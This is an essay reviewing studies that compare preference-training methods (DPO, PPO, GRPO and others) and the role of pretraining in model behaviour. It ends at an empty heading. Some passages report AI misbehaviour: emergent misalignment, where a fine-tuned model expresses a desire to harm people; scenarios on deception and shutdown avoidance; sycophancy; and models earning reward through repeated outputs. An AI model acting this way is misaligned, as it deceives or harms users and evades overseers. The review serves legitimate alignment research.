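In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) agree that policies usually rank responses less accurately than reward models, but dispute the reason. They prove that a policy can rank every correct response above every incorrect one without learning to write correct responses. It can do so by a margin of $\delta$ while the total probability of correct responses rises by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1, a reference model that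 answers correctly once in a million tries could learn this ranking and still answer correctly less than three times in a million.

One experiment tested whether policies are bad judges of answers that are hard to write. It used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy never produced a correct route, yet it distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3% of new cases, slightly better than a reward model's 98.0%. If difficulty in writing made policies bad judges, the policy should have done worse here.

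Razin and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the policy's dependence on exact wording. Training raises the probability of the specific tokens in a chosen response, but it may not raise the probability of a paraphrase, and can even lower it. They trained models to prefer agreeing with a statement to disagreeing with it, then tested them on reworded responses. The reward models still ranked every pair correctly, while the policies ranked only about 2% correctly. But after training on general chat data, policies judged mathematics and code at least as well as reward models did.

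This is a serious objection to one step in Swamy and colleagues' argument, but it doesn't make offline training any better at producing good responses. The policy that could recognize Hamiltonian cycles was useless for finding them. Razin and colleagues didn't follow up with online training, so their experiment doesn't show whether it would have made the policy as good at finding cycles as at recognizing them.

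In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) separated the benefit of a reward model from the benefit of new responses. They used Pythia models and labels simulated from a known reward, so preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. At 2.8 billion parameters, offline DPO had an average win rate of 63.3%. Three rounds of DPO on new responses, judged by a reward model trained on the original data, reached 72.7%. They then trained another policy on the original responses, but blended each label with the reward model's estimated probability that the response would win. This policy reached 68.0%, gaining about half as much over offline DPO as the policy trained on new responses.

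The reward model therefore accounts for much of the gap in this experiment, and the rest may come from the new responses. The benefit of online training also depends on label quality. When Zhang and colleagues reversed 45% of the labels, offline DPO scored 37.6% and online DPO only 11.3%, because the online version kept training on choices made by an unreliable judge.

In another experiment, a policy could memorize randomly reversed labels, while a reward model built on the same network and trained the same way could not. This is evidence that the theorem's central assumption doesn't hold in practice. Even if the two networks could represent the same rewards, ordinary training doesn't lead them to the same ones.

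### Larger models

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a much wider gap at 8 billion parameters in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote the training responses. Offline training never updated it, online training updated it at every step, and semi-online training updated it every 5 to 100 steps. They also ran GRPO online. The table gives accuracy on a set of mathematics problems and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow general instructions.

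| Training | Mathematics | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Semi-online training did almost as well as fully online training, so the responses don't have to come from the latest version of the model. The choice between online and offline data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. On AlpacaEval, online and offline DPO differed by 30 points despite having the same loss, while online DPO and GRPO differed by 8. We would expect the opposite from the shared-objective explanation alone.

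These results confirm that online training can help larger models, but they don't isolate the effect of sampling. The judge was an answer checker for mathematics and an existing reward model for general instructions. An outside source therefore judged each new response, which gave the online runs information that the offline run never had.

Li found a less dramatic result with smaller models. On grade-school mathematics, online reinforcement learning did slightly worse than the best offline methods at 0.5 billion parameters but did best at 1.5 billion.

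Online training can also do worse. *CroCo* (2026) applied both forms of DPO to EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, and tested it on Danish tasks. Offline DPO improved the average score by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. *CroCo* attributes this to the outside reward model, whose biases the policy could keep exploiting as it produced new responses. The advantage of online training therefore varies greatly between experiments and depends on a reliable judge.

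### Whether the gap refutes the shared-objective explanation

The theorem assumes exact optima and networks that can express the same rewards, so the gap doesn't contradict it. The gap shows that ordinary training violates at least one of those assumptions by enough to produce different results. None of these experiments tests whether the gap would persist as the number of labels, network size and training time all grew, with the same reference, $\beta$ and label probabilities in both methods. If it did, it would be a stronger challenge to the theorem.

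The gap limits what we can conclude about real models from the shared-objective explanation. A shared optimum makes two models similar only if both runs get close to it, and the theorem doesn't establish how close they get. In the smaller summarization model, offline DPO gained 23.5 points over the starting model, while online DPO gained 29.9. The shared optimum could explain much of the improvement they have in common, but to explain the remaining 6.4 points, we need to understand how each method learns from limited data.

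## How similar the results are on one base model

The shared-objective explanation predicts that RLHF and DPO will produce models that respond to each prompt in nearly the same way, provided both get close to the optimum. Most experiments check only whether the models get similar test scores, which is a weaker requirement. The gap between those scores ranges from a point or less to more than 40 points, depending on the task, the settings and the size of the model.

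### Four kinds of similarity

Two models can have the same average score and behave quite differently. In the panicking-user example, the shared optimum has an average reward of 1.38. A policy that gives the plan 69% of the time and the brush-off 31% of the time has the same average reward, but it brushes the user off three times as often as the optimum does and never offers reassurance.

Comparing answers to individual prompts is a stricter test than comparing overall scores. If two models each solve 60 out of 100 problems, they may have solved the same 60 or have as few as 20 in common.

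An even stricter test is whether the two models give every response about the same probability, which we could measure with the KL divergence between them. This is the most direct test of whether they have reached the shared optimum, because that optimum is a probability distribution. Comparing individual answers is a partial test, because two models can have the same most likely answer to a prompt even if one gives it 51% of the time and the other 99%.

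Models can also tie because training didn't change anything the test measures. If we train copies of a model to write better summaries and then test them on geography, they will probably all score about the same as the original model, whatever algorithm we used. So we need the original model's score to interpret a tie. Even then, a score that matches the original model's doesn't prove that training changed nothing. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which a model writes several solutions to each problem and then trains on the correct ones. The fine-tuning changed the model but, unlike GRPO, didn't improve its accuracy when it always picked the most likely next token.

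Only matching answers and close distributions test the shared optimum directly, and most of the evidence below consists of averages.

### Variants of DPO

Li compared DPO with 19 alternative losses on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 Instruct, as part of a study of about 240 training runs at four model sizes. The study used the same code, data and optimizer for every loss. The preference pairs came from solutions the models wrote to the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Li then measured how many of 1,319 new problems each model solved. The table gives averages over five runs for some of the better-known losses.

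| Loss | Accuracy (%) | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| IPO | 52.4 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8 | | |
| SimPO | 38.2 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two losses were equally good. With 19 comparisons, at least one p-value would probably fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance alone, so Li divided the threshold by 19, to 0.0026. None of the alternatives was significantly better than DPO by this standard, and only SimPO was significantly worse.

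Li concludes that changing the loss changes accuracy by about one point, but these runs can't establish that the losses are equally good. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across its five runs. If two losses both vary that much, an experiment of this size, with so strict a significance threshold, would usually detect a true difference only if it were at least roughly 7 or 8 points. Li states that the design can reliably detect one-point differences, which is inconsistent with that standard deviation. Without the correction for multiple comparisons, a 95% confidence interval for ORPO's lead over DPO runs from about 1 to 7 points.

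A software bug adds to the uncertainty. It stopped the random seed from changing the order of the training data, and for 12 of the 20 losses, all five runs ended with exactly the same loss value. Yet the accuracies of those runs differ in Li's results, which is hard to explain.

SimPO's low score may be partly due to its settings. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 0.5, so a chosen response reaches the margin only if its average log-probability per token is at least 5 higher than the rejected response's. Its tokens would have to be about 150 times as probable on average, which is a large gap for two solutions that the same model wrote to the same problem.

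The ranking also changed with model size. These scores come from a separate set of Li's runs:

| Training | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| Online RL (GRPO) | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run |

At the smallest size, SFT and DPO each solved 448 problems, although their objectives were quite different. SFT imitated reference solutions and used no comparisons. This tie doesn't show that the two methods are equivalent, because SFT was 5 points ahead at 1.5 billion parameters and DPO was 7 points ahead at 7 billion.

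SimPO ranked last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. Because of the seed bug, Li effectively had only one run per method at 7 billion. Much of SimPO's lead there also seems to come from formatting, since the main score counts an answer only if it appears in the expected format. Under Li's more lenient rule for finding the answer, SimPO would score about 80.9 and SFT about 80.3, which would shrink SimPO's lead over SFT from 9.4 points to 0.6. Formatting mattered even more at 3 billion parameters, where the starting model scored 62.9% under the lenient rule but 10.7% under the strict one.

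Li used default settings for the 20 losses, which makes it hard to tell a bad loss from a badly tuned one. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight methods separately, with at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each. All eight learn from fixed preference pairs without a reward model, and they started from the same fine-tuned model. The table gives their best results on two tasks. For Reddit summaries, the score is how often GPT-4o preferred a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's summary to a reference summary. For ArenaHard, an AI judge scored an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's responses to difficult user requests.

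| Method | How it uses a pair | Summaries | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | 35.6 | 2.6 |
| DPO | compares the responses | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | compares the responses | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | compares the responses | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | compares the responses | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | scores each separately | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | scores each separately | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | scores each separately | 91.4 | 15.2 |
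| ASFT | scores each separately | 87.2 | 13.5 |

On the summaries, every method improved greatly on the starting model, yet all but ASFT ended within 2.4 points of one another, a gap that sampling error could easily produce with 500 test posts. The test may also be too easy to tell the methods apart, since nearly all of them win 90% of the time.

On ArenaHard, the four methods that compare the two responses all beat the four that score them separately. There are 70 ways to choose the top four of eight methods, so a random ranking has a 1 in 70 chance of producing this split. Gorbatovski and colleagues found the same split with Mistral 7B, but no clear split when they trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama on general instructions. They suggest that losses that score responses separately keep adjusting the model on pairs it already ranks correctly, which uses up capacity it needs for harder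 pairs. On this explanation, the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and too little on very hard ones with either kind of loss. They support this hypothesis with small-scale experiments and some measurements on real data.

The split in results doesn't match which methods share the RLHF optimum. Of the four losses that compare responses, only DPO has that optimum, yet IPO, SimPO and ORPO did about as well, so a shared optimum can't explain why the four gave similar results. SimPO and ORPO don't even use a reference policy.

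Tuning may be part of the reason. In the three-response example, lowering IPO's coefficient from 1 to 0.21 made its optimum almost identical to the shared one. Picking the best $\beta$ for each method could similarly produce policies of about the same quality, even when the methods have different optima. Tuning can have a large effect. ASFT normally has no $\beta$, and when Gorbatovski and colleagues added one and tuned it, ASFT's win rate on the summaries rose by 43 points.

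### DPO and reinforcement learning

DPO and PPO-based RLHF have the same ideal optimum, so comparing them is a better test of the shared-objective explanation. Early evidence slightly favored PPO. In 2024, Ivison and colleagues found that it led DPO by an average of 0.7 points, a statistically significant difference. The gaps in some categories were larger, with PPO ahead by 2.9 points on coding and 1.3 on reasoning, and DPO ahead by 2.5 on truthfulness.

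The DPO and PPO models trained on Nectar, a dataset of AI-written responses and rankings, had similar overall scores (58.4 and 58.7) but differed much more on individual skills. The DPO model led by 8.0 points on truthfulness, while the PPO model led by 6.6 on coding and 5.4 on reasoning. Across all the datasets, PPO models were far more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step.

The preference data affected the overall score much more than the algorithm did. When Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on each of 14 datasets, its score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

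DPO came out ahead in a later study, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, in which Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs on Gemma models with 2 billion parameters. They gave each algorithm the same computing budget and searched over three settings for each. Their version of DPO was online, so it didn't have the disadvantage of a fixed dataset. DPO's responses beat the starting model's 69% of the time, both on Reddit summaries and on a helpfulness and harmlessness task. PPO's won 58% of the time on the summaries and 59% on the other task. IPO matched DPO on the summaries but won only 51% of the time on the other task.

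REINFORCE with a baseline, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, also won 69% on both tasks. It maximizes the same kind of KL-penalized reward as PPO, so the form of the objective can't explain the 10- or 11-point gap between them. The penalty coefficient may be one cause. The best runs used 0.05 for REINFORCE with a baseline, 0.1 for PPO and 0.3 for DPO, so their targets were not exactly the same. Spangher and colleagues suspect that PPO's limits on each update, combined with the KL penalty, restricted it too much.

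These win rates are rough because each comes from 200 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the AI judge was right only about 70% of the time. Random mistakes by a judge pull every win rate towards 50%, so the true differences could be larger. Some models also earned high rewards by producing the same output again and again, which readers can't detect from an average reward.

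Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, found yet another order. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, PPO and GRPO from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and with the same reward model. For DPO they sampled the training pairs from the starting model, while PPO and GRPO kept sampling new responses. For models that answer without writing out their reasoning, the results were:

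| Training | Three chat tests | IFBench | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.1 | 15.6 | 28.3 |
| DPO | 19.3 | 17.0 | 34.5 |
| PPO | 25.2 | 16.7 | 36.5 |
| GRPO | 32.1 | 17.7 | 40.5 |

Models trained with the three algorithms scored far apart on the chat tests. On IFBench, which measures whether a model follows precise instructions, they scored within a point of one another and close to their starting scores. DPO's disadvantage is consistent with the general advantage of online training, but the 7-point gap on chat between PPO and GRPO, which are both online, needs another explanation.

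In Li's comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, online reinforcement learning scored 58.0 and DPO scored 49.1. This gap is weaker evidence about the shared optimum than it might seem, because Li's reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so theory gives no reason to expect them to reach DPO's policy. The details of the reinforcement learning algorithm also mattered a great deal. A version of GRPO that computes its updates for whole responses instead of single tokens scored only 39.6, although Li took that score from an earlier point in training.

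Closely related algorithms can still produce models with very similar results. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) trained the same fine-tuned model with three reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO, RLOO and GPG. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the trained models solved 81.0%, 81.5% and 81.0% of the problems respectively, compared with 86.5% for the starting model. GRPO with a stronger KL penalty solved 87.0%. The strength of the penalty mattered more on this measure than the choice among the three algorithms.

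How similar two algorithms look also depends on the data. A recent shortcut for making preference pairs is to pair a response from a large model with one from a small model of the same family, and assume the large model's response is better. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that this works well only with DPO. A developer who compared algorithms on such data would find a difference that might not appear with other data.

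### Ties on one test and gaps on another

At 1.5 billion parameters, Li's trained models differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.47 on the average of three general reasoning tests. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm doesn't matter outside the training distribution, but training on grade-school mathematics hardly changed the reasoning scores with any of the algorithms, so the scores had to be close to each other. The starting model scored 59.3, and the trained models all scored between 59.0 and 59.5. Factual knowledge scores also hardly changed in Ivison and colleagues' experiments. The starting model scored 55.4, and after DPO on 14 datasets the scores were all between 54.7 and 55.7.

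Li started from instruction-tuned models, which had already learned some of what the algorithms might have taught. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, started from base models. In one experiment they trained Llama 3.1 8B on Reddit summaries, first with SFT and then with a preference-training algorithm, and tested it on Reddit posts and news articles. The scores are the percentage of summaries that an AI judge preferred to a human-written one.

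| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 |

On news articles, all three algorithms improved on SFT by more than 20 points and finished within 1.6 points of one another. On Reddit posts, the kind of text the models were trained on, DPO beat PPO by more than 45 points, and PPO did worse than the SFT model it started from. Karouzos and colleagues attribute PPO's poor result partly to its known instability. The PPO run was therefore probably far from any optimum, so something other than a shared optimum must explain why it matched DPO so closely on news articles.

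In the same study, the models' win rates on cooking questions changed very little. Karouzos and colleagues had trained the DPO model on engineering questions. It won 61.5% of the cooking comparisons, and the base model won 61.4%.

### Safety, sycophancy and use of evidence

Few studies compare preference-training algorithms on the behaviour that people usually mean by alignment. The clearest comparison of DPO and PPO is still Ivison and colleagues' study, where PPO scored an average of 2.3 points higher on safety. That lead comes entirely from training on the Chatbot Arena votes, which lowered the DPO model's safety score much more than the PPO model's. On the other four datasets, DPO was ahead by an average of 0.2 points, and all eight scores were within two points of the starting model's. The two algorithms therefore gave similar safety scores when neither changed the model much, but differed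 by 12 points when the data made the model less safe.

Karouzos and colleagues found a similar pattern with OLMo 3 7B. They fine-tuned it on a stronger model's responses to requests about violence. A moderation tool then rated 95.6% of OLMo's responses as safe. Next, they trained it on preference pairs that favored the stronger model's responses. The share rated safe stayed above 95% with KTO or ORPO but fell to 63.1% with DPO. DPO did not cause this drop in Llama 3.1 8B, which stayed above 95%.

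When Karouzos and colleagues used the original safety labels instead, again with OLMo, the results varied even more. On requests about cybercrime, the base model's safety score was 35.9%. DPO applied directly to the base model raised it to 55.2%, and KTO raised it to 74.5%. Two PPO models that had also gone through SFT scored between 36% and 37%, close to the base model's score.

There seems to be no controlled comparison of how DPO and reinforcement learning on the same preferences affect sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. The study then trained 15 DPO models on responses from different pairs of teacher models. The more sycophantic the chosen teacher was relative to the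 rejected one, the more sycophantic the trained model tended to be. This is good evidence that the preference data matter, but without a PPO run on the same pairs, we can't tell whether the algorithm matters too. *TD-DPO* (2026) compared several methods related to DPO on sycophancy in conversations about autism therapy. The method designed for that purpose did best on all three base models.

Work on refusal has a similar gap. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied the same algorithm, DPO, with Chatbot Arena preferences to two versions of a model that differed in the last part of their pretraining. Refusal of harmful requests fell by 9.1 points in the version trained on ordinary web text and by 6.8 points in the version trained on safety-related text.

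*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) compared algorithms on a behaviour related to honesty, which is whether a model relies on a document it has been given when the document contradicts what it memorized. GRPO produced small gains, SFT produced moderate ones, and DPO brought models close to a perfect score on the kind of data they had trained on. The methods used different training signals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. Of the eight attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) with the most influence on this behaviour in the starting model, at least seven were still in the top eight after each kind of training that was checked. Models can therefore behave quite differently while relying on much the same internal parts.

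### How close the output distributions are

The best evidence about whole distributions comes from measures of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarize news articles, again with a stronger model's responses as the preferred ones. The DPO model won 78.5% of comparisons and the GRPO model 80.2%. The researchers also sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and calculated how much they differed in meaning, on a scale where zero means no difference. The models trained offline, including DPO, scored 0.07 to 0.08, while GRPO scored 0.25. So the judge favored the DPO and GRPO models about equally often, but the GRPO model's summaries were about three times as varied.

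The PPO model scored 0.22, so it too was far more varied than the DPO model. This difference matters more for the shared-objective explanation, because PPO and DPO in theory have the same optimum. If both runs had reached it, their diversity would have been the same. The result is evidence that these two models did not have close distributions, but it doesn't contradict the theory, since the runs may have had different effective targets or stopped short of them.

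*What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) found the same kind of mismatch between GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning on GSM8K. It detected no difference in how many problems the models solved when given 8 or 32 attempts at each. But in every run, GRPO made the model's solutions less diverse and the fine-tuning made them more diverse. Even among correct solutions, the share of distinct three-word sequences was 0.44 for GRPO and 0.51 for the fine-tuned models.

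Several studies measure how far a trained model has moved from its starting point. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a length-normalized form of DPO moved a model by an average KL divergence of 0.08 per token on an extraction task. The divergence stopped growing late in training, even though the gap between chosen and rejected responses kept widening. The study describes this drift as mild, but at 0.08 per token, a 75-token response would have a total divergence of about 6.

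Preference training can also leave a model almost unchanged. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) trained a model that answers questions about images, using answers that GPT-4V had corrected. Ordinary DPO hardly changed the probability of the corrected answers, and the KL divergence from the starting model was small. With an extra alignment step before DPO, the final model's divergence from the original was nearly ten times as large. If two algorithms both changed a model as little as ordinary DPO did here, their results would be similar because both stayed near the starting model, whether or not they had the same optimum.

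Two trained models can be equally far from their starting point and still be far from each other. In the earlier example of a reference model that is blunt half the time and warm half the time, a policy that is warm 90% of the time and one that is blunt 90% of the time both have a divergence of 0.37 from the reference, but 1.76 from each other. Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted quality against divergence from the reference for their eight methods, and found that methods which compare responses reached higher quality. Two methods with the same quality and divergence in those plots could still have learned different policies.

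With synthetic data, researchers can construct the target policy and measure a trained model's distance from it directly. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) did this for several objectives and found that standard DPO got closest to the target. This confirms that DPO can approach the target distribution in a simple setting, but the experiment didn't include PPO.

No one appears to have published a measurement of the divergence between a PPO-trained and a DPO-trained language model from the same checkpoint. The calculation is straightforward, and Ivison and colleagues have released their trained models. Li has released the raw outputs of every evaluation, so one could also compare answers problem by problem. A fair test of the shared optimum would need PPO and DPO runs with the same reference policy, preference data and $\beta$, both trained until their policies stopped changing.

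## The case for crediting pretraining

Comparing scores can show how similar two trained models are, but not where their behaviour came from. To investigate that, researchers have to change the pretraining, train different base models in the same way, or test what a base model can do without post-training. All three kinds of experiment suggest that much of the behaviour comes from the base model, though usually less than the strongest version of the pretraining explanation requires.

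### A strong form and a weak form

The strong form of the pretraining explanation is that post-training only selects behaviour the base model already has. Training may make patient answers far more common, for example, but only if the base model could already give them. The weak form is that post-training can teach new behaviour, but the base model determines which changes are easy. The same training will then affect different base models differently, and some behaviours will need much more training than others.

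"Already has" needs a definition, because a base model gives almost any text some tiny probability. If that counted as having an ability, the strong form would be trivially true of every model. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) offers a better test, arguing that it is reasonable to say a model has an ability if a prompt in ordinary language can consistently bring it out.

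For the weak form, the KL penalty roughly measures how easily a model can adopt a behaviour. The penalty is much larger for a behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows than for one it shows often. The weak form is therefore compatible with the shared-objective explanation, in which the reference policy helps determine the optimum.

The best-known statement of the strong form is the superficial alignment hypothesis, from the 2023 paper *LIMA* by Chunting Zhou and colleagues. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 selected examples, with no preference training, and its answers compared well with those of models that had gone through far more post-training. They proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use when responding to users. Lake and colleagues similarly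 conclude that current alignment techniques "capture but do not extend" the useful assistant-like behaviour of base models.

The persona selection model falls between the two forms. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training both selects a character and refines it, so it can change the character's traits. They credit the general idea to earlier writers, including Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous janus in 2022, and say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) defends a version of the weak form. It uses the term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt asks it to play a particular character.

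### Prompting a base model to act as an assistant

Lake and colleagues tested whether prompting alone could make a base model answer like its aligned counterpart. They used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, with one set of questions on controversial topics and another set of open-ended questions. Their simplest prompt contained general instructions and three sample questions with answers written by people. GPT-4 then rated the helpfulness of each model's answers from 1 to 5.

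| Llama 2 7B | Controversial topics | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, question only | 2.21 | 3.08 |
| Base model, instructions and three examples | 4.00 | 4.34 |
| Aligned model (Llama 2 Chat) | 4.78 | 4.94 |

The prompt closed about 70% of the gap between the base model and the aligned one, without changing any parameters. This is good evidence that the base model could already do much of what makes an assistant helpful. The result doesn't show whether a better prompt would have closed the rest of the gap or whether post-training had added something the base model lacked.

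A second experiment tested whether prompting could get the base model to reproduce the aligned model's particular answers. Similarity here is the share of distinct word stems that two answers have in common. On the open-ended questions, two answers from Llama 2 Chat to the same question had an average similarity of 0.34, and the closest of five answers from the prompted base model scored 0.33. On controversial topics, the figures were 0.36 and 0.31.

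However, the prompts that achieved this included a summary of the answer the base model was supposed to match. The base model therefore had to write up an outline in the style of an assistant, which is much easier than deciding what an assistant should say. The experiment also compares the best of five answers with an average. A user normally gets one answer, and a model that behaves well once in five tries is not usefully aligned. Post-training may mostly make good behaviour reliable, and this experiment doesn't measure reliability.

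Lake and colleagues did find that post-training changed how often points appeared together in one answer. A single answer from Llama 2 Chat often covered points that the base model made only across several answers, and Llama 2 Chat was much more likely to present both sides of controversial questions.

### Evidence that training selects a character

If post-training selects a character, training on one narrow task should change behaviour on unrelated tasks, because the narrow task is evidence of what the character is like. Marks and colleagues point to *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also expresses a desire to harm people. They argue that the model has learned from human text that a person who secretly puts vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the model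 learns to write the same code without becoming broadly misaligned. This difference is hard to explain if the model is learning only a coding habit.

Wang and colleagues found a feature inside GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment. The same feature is active when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining documents. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have strengthened a feature the model already used to represent such characters.

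These results support the idea that pretraining supplies the characters. They don't show that it supplies alignment, because it supplied the malicious character too, and a small fine-tuning dataset was enough to bring it out. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the internal evidence may be biased, because features that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. Researchers would then find more of them even if post-training had created many others. Marks and colleagues also leave open whether models will remain as persona-like when developers use much more reinforcement learning.

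### Changing what the pretraining data say about AI

Tice and colleagues tested the influence of pretraining directly by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models on different data. Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first trained on ordinary text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. These documents made up about 1% of the data. The AI systems chose the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

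The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios about topics such as deception and avoiding shutdown, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers held back the rest to see whether the effect would generalize. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices the base models made, before any post-training.

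| Pretraining data | Questions with related documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. On the questions with related documents, and with a system prompt to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining data included text about aligned AI. Because the post-training was the same, the 25-point difference must come from something earlier.

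This is the most direct evidence for the weak form, at least for alignment. It is less clear evidence that post-training is weak, because the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test concerned an AI system's own decisions. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. A fair comparison would include data about deception and shutdown in post-training as well.

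The results for misaligned AI are also much weaker than those for aligned AI. Random guessing would pick the misaligned option 50% of the time, so the scores of 45% and 51% are both close to chance. After post-training, the model that had read about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If so, the base model still matters, but we can't predict a trained model's behaviour from the base model's alone.

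The experiment also trained only one model per condition, because each pretraining run took about 20,000 GPU-hours. Small differences between conditions could therefore be chance. The two-option questions measure which action a model picks in a described scenario, but the model may act differently as an agent with tools. The documents about aligned AI did not protect a model against emergent misalignment, so harmful fine-tuning could still undo the benefit.

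Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents much later. In one version, they trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from the documents about aligned AI. After post-training, it made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. The timing therefore made little difference. Training on many documents about aligned AI seems to have been what mattered, and a developer could do that after pretraining.

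### Training on random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before training. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 points. Rewarding answers at random, each with a probability of one half, raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding certain incorrect answers raised it by 24.1.

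A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so the improvement has to draw on something the model had already learned. Shao and colleagues found one candidate, which is writing Python code while solving a problem. The original model did this in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. During training with each of the spurious rewards, the share of solutions with code rose to around 90% or more.

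But the switch to code can't explain the whole gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, raising the share of code from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points, and using code every time would have added 11.5. The rest of the 21.4-point gain must have come from better solutions, with or without code, or from something less interesting, such as finishing answers in the right format.

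Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from spurious rewards, and some got worse. This would count against the strong form if it meant that any training will bring out good behaviour. The result fits the weak form better, because the same procedure had very different effects on different base models.

#### How a random reward can have an effect

In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can usefully change a token's probability. Random rewards push each kind of answer up about as often as down, so without clipping we might expect them to cancel out. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 90% can't become 20% more likely, since its probability can't exceed 100%, so the limit never blocks an increase for that token but can block a decrease. For a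 rare token, it can block both. On balance, random updates therefore make common tokens more common, which strengthens the model's existing habits.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this. It finds that clipping under random rewards mainly makes the model's outputs less random, and that the clipping bias is too small to explain the gains. It argues that stronger models improve because they write fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

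#### Whether Qwen had seen the test

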